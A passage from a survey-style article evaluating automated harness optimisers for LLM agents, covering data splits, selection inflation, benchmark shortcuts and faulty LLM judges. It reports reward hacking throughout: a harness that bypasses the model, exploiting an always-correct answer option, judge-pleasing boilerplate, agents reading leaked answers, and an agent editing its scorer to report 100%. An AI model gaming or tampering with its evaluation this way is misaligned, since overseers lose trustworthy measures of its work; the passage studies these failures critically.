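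The reasoning is sensible, but it rests on little evidence. The benchmark has 89 tasks, and if each runs once, a score of 64% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Some of what the proposer diagnoses may therefore be noise.

### Reported gains and data splits

Lee and colleagues tested Meta-Harness on three kinds of task. In the table, ACE is a hand-designed harness that builds up notes from past cases. Terminus-KIRA is one of the hand-designed harnesses that the command-line search started from.

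| Task | Cases used in the search | Cases used for the final score | Comparison | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Three datasets | Separate test sets from the same datasets | 40.9% (ACE) | 48.6% |
| Text classification | The same three datasets | Nine other datasets | 70.2% (ACE) | 73.1% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 250 problems | 200 other problems | 34.1% (no retrieval) | 38.8% |
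| Terminal-Bench 2 with Opus 4.6 | 89 tasks | The same 89 tasks | 74.7% (Terminus-KIRA) | 76.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 with Haiku 4.5 | 89 tasks | The same 89 tasks | 33.7% (Terminus-KIRA) | 37.6% |

The result on nine unseen datasets is good evidence that the classification harness generalises. Most of the gain on the original three datasets came from one, on predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%.

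In the mathematics experiment, the harness retrieves solved problems from a large collection and shows them to the model. The gain of 4.7 points is an average over five models, four of which were not used in the search. But a standard retrieval method that compares texts by meaning reached 38.1%, only 0.7 points below the evolved code.

Terminal-Bench 2 consists of long command-line jobs, such as compiling a large program or recovering a damaged database. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a harness and to report its results. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that other teams tune on it too. They also checked the harness for text copied from particular tasks. That check can't remove selection inflation, because the harness was chosen as the best of many candidates on those same tasks. Its gain with Opus 4.6 is less than two tasks.

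*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AHE, which also used these 89 tasks both to search and to report results. A coding agent edits seven types of component, including prompts, tools and memory, and predicts which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break. AHE checks the predictions in the next round and undoes edits that failed. Over ten rounds, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The final harness was also tested on SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software bugs that the search had not used. It solved 75.6% of them, only two bugs more than the original harness (75.2%), but used 12% fewer tokens.

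On average, the agent had predicted 51.4% of the tasks that an edit fixed, but only 11.1% of those that the edit broke.

### Spending the same budget on more attempts

By the end of a search, an optimiser has attempted every search task many times. A fair comparison should therefore give the original harness the same number of attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision that repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Every method had five attempts per task:

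- Repeated sampling makes five independent attempts with the original harness and picks one.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the original harness, but each attempt starts from a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution, a version of AHE, attempts every task once per round and then rewrites a harness that all the tasks share.
- Harness scaling rewrites the harness separately for each task between attempts.

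The table shows the average success rates. The first column covers three models, and the other two cover two of those models.

| Method | Final answer, no unit tests | Final answer, with unit tests | Solved at least once in five attempts, with unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 72.9% | – |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 84.3% | 91.8% |
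| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 75.8% | 86.2% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 82.6% | 89.3% |

Without unit tests, the model had to judge its own work, and harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness unchanged. With GPT-5.4, harness evolution lowered the success rate from 75.3% to 69.7%, while repeated sampling raised it to 79.2%.

With unit tests, harness evolution scored 75.8% and repeated sampling 86.0%, but this difference makes harness evolution look worse than it is. Repeated sampling used the tests to pick an attempt that passed, whereas the evolved harness had a single attempt at its final answer. A user with a new task and no tests couldn't pick a passing attempt this way. In the last column, which is a fairer comparison, five attempts during harness evolution solved 86.2% of tasks at least once, and five attempts with the original harness solved 86.0%. Rewriting the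 shared harness between attempts therefore helped solve almost no additional tasks.

Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten attempts with Opus 4.6 and again found no advantage for harness evolution. But they switched off the component of AHE that looks for useful harness designs in outside sources, and they ran each task once per round, while Lin and colleagues ran each task at least twice in the original version.

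They also read the edits to find out why the gains were small. Most edits were reasonable but recorded the fix for one failure. For example, when an agent miscounted the tokens in a dataset, harness scaling added the correct counting procedure and facts about that dataset's columns to the prompt. The agent then passed the task, but these facts are useless for any other task. A competent agent could often have found such fixes itself in a single attempt, and the hardest tasks stayed unsolved.

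*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested three ways of searching for workflow code on competition mathematics. ADAS and ShinkaEvolve evolve the code, while a much simpler search asks a model for 50 independent programs and keeps the best. All three searches selected programs using problems from the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, the programs they chose did worse than a hand-written program that takes a majority vote over several answers.

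The winners' scores fell by more than ten points from 2024 to 2025, while the majority vote's score fell by about five. The vote had not been selected for its 2024 score, so its fall probably reflects harder problems in 2025. Much of the winners' additional fall looks like the result of selecting them on 2024 scores that were inflated by chance. When Gideoni and colleagues rescored the most promising candidates with more runs before choosing, even the simple search found a program about as good as a vote over ten answers.

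An evolved harness could still be the better choice, because the search is run only once, while repeated sampling uses extra compute on every new task. This depends on whether the harness also helps with tasks outside the search.

### Whether the gains reach new tasks

Wang and colleagues tested this by splitting Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 training, 10 validation and 34 test tasks. They let the proposer use the unit tests for the training tasks, and used the validation tasks to choose which harness to keep.

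| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The average gain was zero, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of severe overfitting. But the test was too small to show that the harness was useless. If a fifth of the outcomes changed between the two harnesses, a comparison on 34 tasks could reliably detect only a gain of about 21 points. Treating the three models as independent tests would lower this to about 12 points, and averaging two runs per task, as Wang and colleagues did, would lower it somewhat further. The test could easily have missed a gain the size of AHE's original 7.3 points. The ten validation tasks were also a poor basis for choosing a harness, because a single run on them has a standard error of about 14 points.

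In *Workflow, Not Prose*, Kao and Huang studied agents that answer questions from databases. They used a loop that reads failures and proposes changes to the workflow, with optional human review. They let the loop read failures from only eight of the 12 datasets in their benchmark. In the final workflow, one agent studies the data, another answers the questions, and a third checks each answer by working it out again from the data.

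| Datasets | Questions | Single agent | Final workflow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 whose failures the loop had read | 37 | 0.547 | 0.654 | +0.107 |
| The other 4 | 17 | 0.451 | 0.422 | −0.029 |
| All 12 | 54 | 0.515 | 0.577 | +0.062 |

The split suggests that the workflow suited the eight datasets on which Kao and Huang developed it, although four datasets are too few to show that it does harm elsewhere. The last row alone makes it look like a general improvement. The workflow also cost 1.9 times as much per question, and Kao and Huang did not test how a single agent would do with the same budget.

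Kao and Huang audited the traces after submission and found another fault. For one dataset of news articles, a prompt instructed the agent to download the public answer labels instead of classifying the articles. The download worked in 85 to 90% of the single agent's attempts and raised its score on that dataset to about 0.80. A sandbox had blocked the download in the final workflow's runs. When they reran the single agent in the same sandbox, it scored 0.45, and the table uses this corrected figure.

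Newer optimisers separate their data more carefully. *HarnessCompass* (2026) searches on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and reports results on the other 450 separately. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes tasks from five benchmarks in every training batch, so that each edit has to work for all of them. It also adds a final test on five benchmarks that the first stage of the search never used. In *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026), a new harness replaces the current one only if it improves the validation score, and the final harness is then tested on both new cases from the same dataset and cases from other datasets.

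### Long games

Wang and colleagues did find that rewriting the harness clearly helped in long, unfamiliar games with detailed feedback. They turned to these games because they suspected that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for improvement, since a capable model needs only a command line to solve most of the benchmark's solvable tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover even the goal. The score for each level depends on the squared ratio of the actions a person needs to the actions the agent used, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the marks. In one version of the experiment, the agent played 25 games with a fixed harness. In the other, it could write its own notes, instructions and tools while playing. Letting it write these raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8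 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra, a relative gain of about 80% in each case.

Tools were important to this improvement. Opus wrote about 11 per game and used them about 130 times, for example to compare two screens and list what had changed. With only notes, scores improved much less, to 59.3 with Opus and 25.9 with GPT-5.6 Terra. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 with the fixed harness, 1.5 with notes and 100 with tools. However, the full version scored lower than the fixed harness in four of the 25 games with Opus and six with GPT-5.6 Terra.

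The gains were smaller on EdgeBench, where agents had 12 hours to improve at each of five games, including the dungeon game NetHack and a theme park simulator. Rewriting the harness raised the average score by 13.3% with Opus 4.8 and 8.5% with GPT-5.4, or about 11% overall.

The agent rewrote its harness separately for each game, using feedback from that game, so these experiments did not test whether a harness works on other games. On EdgeBench, the result was the best score the agent reached during the run. Fitting the harness to one game is harmless if that game is the whole task. The results show that a model can build useful tools for itself during a long job, but they don't support using one evolved harness for many different jobs.

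### Splitting a gain into three parts

A test on new tasks shows how much of a gain carries over, but not what produced it. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, developed a method for separating the causes. It compares the original harness $H_0$ and the evolved harness $\hat H$ with two extra versions:

1. An analysis agent scores $H_0$ and $\hat H$ on the same cases and tests whether the difference is statistically significant. If it isn't, the analysis stops.
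2. The agent measures how many model calls or tokens each harness uses, and gives the original the same budget as the evolved one. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many calls, for instance, the original might run ten times and take a majority vote. This gives the compute-matched baseline, $H_0^{\text{scale}}$.
3. The agent searches the evolved code, prompts and logs for shortcuts, such as stored answers or rules based on how the benchmark was built. It disables each one with the smallest possible change and leaves everything else in place. This gives the neutralised harness, $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$.
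4. A person reviews the compute match and the disabled shortcuts.

With $S$ for the score, the three parts of the gain are

$$\begin{aligned} O &= S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}),\\ T &= S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0),\\ G &= S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}}). \end{aligned}$$

The whole gain, $S(\hat H) - S(H_0)$, is the sum of $O$, $T$ and $G$. $O$ is the part due to detected overfitting, $T$ is the part that test-time scaling could have produced without a new harness, and $G$ is the remainder, which may include general improvements.

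In one SWE-bench run, for example, Meta-Harness evolved a harness for a small Qwen model, and the model solved 13 more of the 48 search tasks with it. The new code included a warning against patches that add 12 or more lines or delete eight or more, because successful fixes in the search set were usually short. Disabling this warning lost three tasks, so $O$ is 3. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls. Giving the original harness three attempts per task instead of two roughly matched that number of calls and solved three more tasks, so $T$ is 3. The other seven tasks make up $G$ and came from changes such as a message to the model when an edit had not changed any file, which would be useful in any software project.

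$O$ is a lower bound on overfitting because the audit can miss a shortcut or find one too entangled with other code to remove. The effect of any remaining shortcut counts towards $G$, so $G$ is an upper bound on general improvement. $G$ can also include selection inflation, because neither extra version corrects for it.

The lower bound holds only if the audit is right about what counts as a shortcut. Ding and colleagues use "overfitting" broadly, for any mechanism that exploits a pattern specific to the benchmark, even if the gain carries over to new cases from the same benchmark. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, a rule that tomatoes may be in the fridge would help in most real kitchens as well as in a simulated one.

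### What the gains consisted of

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of optimiser, benchmark and task model, and 21 of them had significant gains. On average, $O$ made up 54% of the gain, $T$ 14% and $G$ the remaining 32%. In 14 of the 21, $O$ and $T$ together made up more than half. Averaging the published results separately for each benchmark gives a more informative picture:

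| Benchmark | Significant gains | $O$ | $T$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice questions on advanced mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (giving many valid and varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall figure of 54% could therefore have been much lower with a different choice of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath supplied 13 of the 21 results, and both contain patterns that are easy to exploit.

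On CREATE, the optimisers' gains came mostly from extra model calls. One evolved harness made 20 calls per question, and the original harness achieved 49% of the gain when given the same budget. With another model, the original harness did better than the evolved one at the same budget. Gains from extra calls may well carry over to new questions, but a developer could get them without running an optimiser.

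### A controller that never calls the model

The most extreme case comes from ALFWorld, where an agent does jobs such as heating an object in the microwave and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer, evolved a harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. The code grew from 66 lines to 503, and the success rate on the 50 search games rose from 0% to 100%, but the final program never calls the model.

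The program follows fixed rules. It matches the job description against a few sentence patterns to find the object and its destination. It then looks up the object in a table of 47 objects and their likely locations, and searches those places in turn. It goes to the microwave if the job mentions heating, the sink for cleaning, and the fridge for cooling.

This program would have passed an ordinary held-out test, since it succeeded in 93.3% of 120 new games. Ding and colleagues had kept several types of job out of the search games, including all the cooling jobs, so the program's rule for cooling can't have come from those games. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 put information about the benchmark from its training into the code.

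This program plays ALFWorld quickly, cheaply and reliably. But its score doesn't measure the small model's ability, and it could fail in a simulator that used other words for the same jobs. Lee and colleagues had argued that coding models tend to write coherent algorithms instead of brittle, hard-coded solutions, and that overfitting in code is easy to spot. This run is a counterexample to the first claim but supports the second, because anyone who opens the file can see the table of objects.

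### An answer option that is always right

Many LiveMath questions include an option stating that another option is true but that a stronger statement is also true. This option appears in 21 of the 35 search questions and is correct in all 21. All three optimisers in the study found this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the wording and returns that option without calling the model, SkillOpt made it the default choice in its advice document, and AHE added a rule to the prompt.

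The same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions, and is again always right. Splitting the test score of the harness for Qwen3.5-0.8B by whether the option is present shows where its accuracy comes from:

| Test questions | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| With the option | 53 of 53 | 100% |
| Without the option | 22 of 71 | 31% |
| All | 75 of 124 | 60% |

A program that always chose this option when it was available, and got every other question wrong, would score 43%. Without that comparison, a developer who saw the 60% might think the small model had become fairly good at advanced mathematics. Making the comparison takes no special tools, only a guess about which feature of the questions the harness exploits.

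### When most of the gain remains

On SWE-bench, the audit found few shortcuts and extra attempts accounted for little of the gain, so most of it remained as $G$. In the clearest case, a harness for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 16 more search tasks, and 15 of these counted towards $G$. The main change detects when the model writes a command in a form the harness can't read. This change isn't specific to the benchmark, and the harness also improved results on the test tasks.

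But a high $G$ does not guarantee a useful harness. In two other SWE-bench runs, $G$ was 100% of the gain, yet the evolved harness did worse than the original on the 50 test tasks. On the 48 search tasks, the evolved harnesses had gained only four and six tasks. By McNemar's exact test, a net gain of four tasks has a p-value of 0.125 if the new harness failed no task that the original solved, and a higher one if it did. Ding and colleagues found the four-task gain significant using a different test, which resamples the cases. Luck and selection could explain much of both results.

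In 13 of the 15 combinations that didn't involve ALFWorld, the gain was smaller on new tasks than on the search set, and in eight it was less than half as large.

### Choosing by validation score

Ding and colleagues also checked whether a validation set would have prevented these problems. In 16 runs of Meta-Harness, they kept the harness with the highest search score and the one with the highest validation score, and ran both on the test set. The proposer could see each candidate's overall validation score, but not the validation cases or their individual results.

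Choosing by validation score gave a better test result in 10 of the 16 runs and a worse one in 6. If the two ways of choosing were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. On average, choosing by validation score improved results by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench and 0.8 on LiveMath, but slightly worsened them on CREATE. In 14 of the 16 runs, the test gain was still smaller than the gain reported during the search.

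The validation sets for LiveMath and SWE-bench had only 18 and 24 cases, so their scores were noisy. Larger sets would reduce the noise, but more questions of the same kind would not expose the LiveMath shortcut. The validation questions contain the same always-correct option, so a harness that exploits it scores well on them too.

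## Shortcuts that held-out tasks share, and scorers that can be fooled, 2026

Other benchmarks have regularities that are harder to notice than the always-correct option in LiveMath. The useful files may have shorter names, the search tool may list them first, or the documents may all follow one layout. An optimiser can write a rule that relies on any of these, and the rule will work equally well on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. It may fail when the pipeline reads documents from elsewhere.

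Held-out tasks usually also use the same scorer as the search tasks. If the scorer is a language model that gives higher scores to certain phrases, a prompt that produces those phrases will also score well on held-out tasks.

### Shortcuts tied to one task or to a whole benchmark

In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish task-specific shortcuts from benchmark-wide ones. A harness with a task-specific shortcut might recognise the identifier of one question and open the document that contains its answer. This doesn't help with new questions, so a held-out test like the one Wang and colleagues ran can expose it. A benchmark-wide shortcut raises the score on both the tasks used in the search and the held-out tasks.

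Zhu and colleagues take their example from OfficeQA Full, a set of 246 questions about 697 US Treasury documents published between 1939 and 2025. The tables give amounts in thousands, millions or billions, so an agent that picks the wrong unit can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Zhu and colleagues found 66,951 lines that state a unit, and 95.2% of them are just before a table. An agent could therefore read the line above a table instead of working out which unit applies. Held-out questions about the same documents would not expose this shortcut, which could fail on reports that give the units in column headings or footnotes.

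The 95.2% figure overstates how reliable the rule would be, because only 67.6% of the tables have such a line directly above them. Important information can also come after a table. One table in the April 1980 bulletin has its unit above it and, below it, a note about payments excluded from the totals.

Filtering the proposer's edits doesn't solve the problem. *HarnessCompass* rejects edits tied to a particular task, but an instruction to read the line above the table would pass because it mentions no question, file or answer.

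### How CHASE works

Zhu and colleagues developed CHASE (Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution), which looks for benchmark-wide shortcuts by changing how a benchmark presents its tasks. The tasks and answers stay the same. Let $G_{\text{rel}}$ be the evolved harness's gain over the original harness on the benchmark as released, and $G_b$ its gain when the benchmark is presented in a changed form $b$. The lost gain is

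$$\Delta_b = G_{\text{rel}} - G_b.$$

Suppose the original harness scores 60% on the released form of the tasks and the evolved one scores 70%. On the changed form, they score 55% and 58%. The gain falls from 10 points to 3, so the lost gain is 7 points. If changing the tasks had only made them harder and lowered both scores by 5 points, the lost gain would be zero.

On OfficeQA, CHASE ran three rounds of the following procedure:

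1. The proposer reads scores and traces from 49 questions and writes three new harnesses. CHASE rejects any harness that loses more than five points of gain under a change already in its archive. From the rest, including the current and original harnesses, it keeps the one with the highest score on the released form.
2. Another coding agent, the challenger, studies the new harness and suggests eight changes to the presentation, such as different file names or a different layout for search results. Its goal is to make the harness's gain disappear.
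3. A program checks that each change preserves the questions, answers, document contents, tools and scoring. The change must also follow the same rule for every question.
4. CHASE tests two of the remaining changes on 49 other questions and picks the one with the larger lost gain.
5. It measures the lost gain again on 24 new questions, because the measurement in the previous step is subject to selection inflation. If the lost gain is at least 7.5 points, the change joins the archive and restricts later edits.

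After the last round, CHASE picks the best harness that satisfies the whole archive and scores it once on 76 sealed questions.

The confirmation step matters. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, one change had a lost gain of 4.4 points when CHASE selected it but −1.6 points on new questions.

### A run on Treasury documents

In the first round on OfficeQA, the proposer loosened the search so that a text had to match only one word of the query instead of all of them. It also added an instruction to "keep an explicit unit for every operand". The new harness gained 8.2 points. The challenger flagged that the harness might rely on the usual positions of units and notes, and proposed collecting them above each table.

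The change that CHASE actually ran was simpler. It moved the text of each search result into a different field of the JSON output and labelled it as table context, but kept the text in the same order. The 8.2-point gain became a 5.1-point loss. On new questions the lost gain was 14 points, so the change went into the archive.

The result suggests that the harness depended on the format of the search results, but not that it used the position of the units, an explanation Zhu and colleagues call a conjecture. When they also moved the units and notes above the tables, the harness's score stayed the same, with a 95% interval of about four points either way. This test couldn't show whether the harness looked for units above tables, because most of the units were already there.

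In the second round, all three new harnesses lost more than five points of gain under the archived change, so CHASE returned to the original. One of the rejected harnesses gained 15.3 points on the released form and 9.2 on the changed form. The harness that CHASE accepted in the third round gained 4.1 points on the released form and 0.0 on the changed form. CHASE limits only how much gain a harness may lose between the two forms, so it can reject a harness that does better on both than one it accepts.

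On the 76 sealed questions, the final harness scored 68.9% and the original 68.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. On FinanceBench, with a different task model, both scored 73.2%. CHASE had rejected a gain that depended on the output format, but there is little evidence that it found a better harness for these documents.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a guarantee. In the simplest case, one archived change removes every shortcut. With $m$ forms of the benchmark in the archive and $n$ sealed questions, the true lost gain then exceeds the largest measured one by at most

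$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2m/d)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-d$. For two forms, 76 questions and $d = 0.05$, this margin is 68 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 3,500 questions. The guarantee also requires the archived changes to remove all the shortcuts between them, which nobody can check on a real benchmark.

### Planted shortcuts and software bugs

Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, a set of 320 artificial bookkeeping tasks, to measure the effect of known shortcuts. In each task, the agent must find the two relevant documents among 12 and do a calculation. In the released form, the relevant documents tend to have shorter names, sit in shallower folders and appear earlier in search results. In the neutral form, these features no longer help identify them.

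The main rival was HarnessEvolve, an optimiser that learns from successful reference runs and tests each edit on earlier batches of tasks. The table shows results on 208 test tasks:

| Harness | Score, released form | Score, shortcuts removed | Lost gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.89% | 15.22% | – |
| Meta-Harness | 82.05% | 19.87% | −4.49 |
| HarnessCompass | 80.45% | 14.74% | −0.96 |
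| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% | 8.65 |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% | −17.79 |

HarnessEvolve did best on the released form, but lost most of its gain when the shortcuts were removed. CHASE led it by 20 points on the neutral form (95% interval 15 to 25), so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Reliance on shortcuts may not explain the whole drop in scores, because the neutral form also makes the evidence harder to reach. In every neutral task, one of the two relevant documents has its key record in a part that takes an extra call to read, and the agent can make only six such calls. CHASE's lead may therefore come partly from using these limited calls better, rather than entirely from avoiding shortcuts.

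The evidence from real software is much weaker. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks in real code repositories, the challenger put markers around the description of each task and reversed the order of the fields in the tool output. Zhu and colleagues ran each harness five times on 21 test tasks, or 105 runs per form. The numbers of successful runs follow from the published percentages:

| Harness | Successes, released form | Successes, changed form | Gain, released form (points) | Gain, changed form (points) |
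|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 60 | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 | 8.57 | 3.81 |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 | 11.43 | 10.48 |

HarnessEvolve's gain over the original harness fell by more than half on the changed form, but the drop amounts to five runs. HarnessEvolve had four fewer successes there, and the original harness had one more. The confidence intervals for the differences between CHASE and HarnessEvolve include zero.

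The drop in gain that put this change into the archive was also unreliable. For an earlier CHASE harness, the change had raised the gain by 16 points on ten discovery tasks and lowered it by 16 points on ten confirmation tasks, so the effect may be mostly noise. CHASE's gain over the original harness on the released form has better support, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 22.9 points.

### Which regularities an agent may use

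A harness is supposed to adapt to its task, so Zhu and colleagues don't count a regularity as a shortcut if solving the task requires it. In a multiple-choice test, a harness may learn to write "Answer: C" in the format the scorer accepts, but it shouldn't prefer option C just because C is often correct. A coding agent may learn how a repository runs its tests, but it shouldn't look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

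Other cases depend on how people will use the pipeline. The archived change on OfficeQA renamed and nested a field in the search output. If a company's search tool guarantees its field names, a harness can reasonably rely on them, and the company would not care if the harness lost its gain under different names. Zhu and colleagues accept this point and would let developers exclude such changes.

The change that CHASE archived on FinanceBench is even more debatable. It added a field stating that the boundary of each search result was offset by ten lines, although the text and its line numbers were unchanged. Using this field would mean relying on misleading information from the harness's own tool, which is a weakness but hardly a shortcut.

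A developer therefore has to decide which features will stay the same when the pipeline is in use before treating a lost gain as a fault. The checks in CHASE can confirm that a change preserves the task, but they can't show which features will stay the same.

### Prompts that learn a judge's favourite phrases

CHASE keeps the scorer fixed, so it can't reveal a harness that exploits the scorer. Wahi (2026) describes such failures in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, drawing on several months of running prompt optimisers on contracts, compliance checks and code reviews.

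In one set of tasks, an agent had to find faulty clauses and explain what was wrong with them. A language model then judged whether each explanation agreed with a human reviewer's. The judge put too much weight on particular words. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services contract. The agent explained that the target was outside the contractor's control, while the reviewer had written that it belonged in another type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

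The optimiser responded by making the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faulty clauses. Some of the new passes may have been deserved, since the judge had been rejecting valid explanations. But the score no longer showed whether an explanation was good or just contained the right terms.

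The judge also made errors that consistently favoured tidy work. It gave one program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The judge praised the program's conventional style, but the program kept reserving memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. An optimiser can exploit a consistent preference like this much more easily than random errors.

Faults elsewhere in the scoring can be just as harmful. In one of Wahi's systems, an import error had marked contracts with missing tax clauses as acceptable. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the scorer counted these reports as mistakes, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In another, a rewrite replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the program gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. That score happened to be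 closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the optimiser kept the broken prompt.

Training a model's weights against a judge can cause similar problems. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied self-play (a model learning from its own outputs) with a judge that had no reference answers. The training produced errors that the judge found plausible. Prompting the judge to work out the answers again did not remove the problem.

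### Judges that overfit

A developer can try to fix a judge by tuning its prompt against human ratings, but then the judge can overfit too. Wahi's team tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until it gave the same score as the human experts on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it agreed with the reference scores on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. (Another passage gives the size of the tuning set as 10.)

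If the full set included the 15 tuning directories with the same results, the judge matched 12 of those but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the difference may come from the reference scores. Human experts had scored only the 15 directories, and a model tuned to imitate the experts had scored the other 39, so the 41% mostly measures agreement with that model.

Four further rounds of rewriting the scoring guide did not raise agreement above the original judge's 46.3% across all 54 directories. Agreement rose to 51.9% only when the team made the judge write its reasons before its score. Wahi treats this as evidence that a fixed output order works better than more detailed instructions. But the gain over the original judge is only three directories, from one run per version, so it could be chance.

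A judge that agrees with people today may stop agreeing with them when users or company policies change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this judge drift. They ran judges on streams of 500 turns from shopping conversations and retuned the prompts during each stream with GEPA and four other optimisers. Retuning could restore agreement after the ratings shifted, but no optimiser or schedule was best in every setting. Human ratings were available for every turn as soon as the judge had scored it, whereas a deployed system would usually get fewer ratings, and get them later.

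### Access to the answers or the scorer

An agent can also score well by finding the expected answers instead of exploiting a judge's preferences. In some of Wahi's early runs, the working environment still contained results from previous evaluations, and agents used the answers stored there. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test. In a clean environment, the same setup passed 68.1%. The team noticed because the agents had given the same answer as the reference in a case where the reference was wrong in a way that no sensible analysis would reproduce.

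An agent that can edit its scorer can make the result meaningless. When *Harmony Harness* (2026) deliberately removed the protection from its scoring files, the agent altered the scorer and the run reported 100% on every measure. Even with the scoring files intact, a winning harness in the same project scored well on security but produced insecure code.

Agents don't always exploit such weaknesses. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found 24 tasks in the AutoLab benchmark that an agent could pass without the intended skill, but several agents solved some of them properly. For 19 of the 24 tasks, the weakness came from hidden information that the agent could reach or from the scoring process. Another agent could still exploit these weaknesses, as could an optimiser that tries many harnesses.

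Similar problems occur in self-improving agents, which repeatedly rewrite their own harness. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, found edits in real runs that raised the score without improving ability or that broke rules such as limits on authorisation. These edits often survived in the versions leading to the best agent. But *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that reward hacking, meaning gains on a measure without the intended benefit, declined over successive harnesses on a type of task not used to select them. Agents wrote faster code for graphics chips, and the researchers checked how much of the speedup remained when real training programs used the code. They could not tell which rewrites had reduced the reward hacking.

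### Why prompts, selection and weights are exposed differently

A developer can improve a score by rewriting a prompt, by generating several answers and selecting the best, or by training the model's weights. All three methods can exploit a faulty scorer, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares how they do so.

Selection can return only answers that the model already produces, but generating more answers makes rare scoring errors more dangerous. If a bad answer that the scorer overrates appears once in 200 attempts, it will turn up in about 5% of batches of ten and 92% of batches of 500. A prompt edit can make such an answer common across all later requests, and a one-line edit may change behaviour more than a long one. Training can also make rare behaviour common, but the resulting weights are much harder to inspect than a prompt edit, which people can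 read.

It might seem that a method which can change behaviour less is safer. Wahi shows with a small calculation that this depends on where the scorer makes its errors. A model has five possible answers, and two scorers overrate different ones:

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
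| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true quality starts at 0.31. Scorer A overrates two rare answers. As the number of attempts to select from grows, true quality first rises to 0.68, because the good answer c often wins, then falls towards 0.10 as the rare answer e appears in more batches. With a simple formula that stands in for a prompt with limited influence, true quality ends at 0.60, because the formula can't shift enough probability to e.

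Scorer B overrates the most common answer, and with this scorer the same limit gives no protection. The prompt's true quality falls to 0.04 while its measured score reaches 0.87. Selection and a formula that stands in for training also make the answers worse.

This calculation shows why limiting a prompt's length or the number of edits may not stop an optimiser from exploiting a scorer. It didn't involve a language model, so it doesn't show how often either pattern occurs. The methods can also reinforce one another. A prompt may make an answer that the scorer overrates more common, selection may then pick that answer more often, and training on the selected answers can make the model more likely to produce it.

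Wahi also points out that new questions and new scorers catch different faults. Testing a prompt on new questions with the same judge can expose memorised answers, but not a phrase that the judge always rewards. Another judge may expose the phrase, unless it rewards it too, but rescoring the old questions won't show whether the prompt works on new ones.

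## Safeguards and what they achieve, 2025 to 2026

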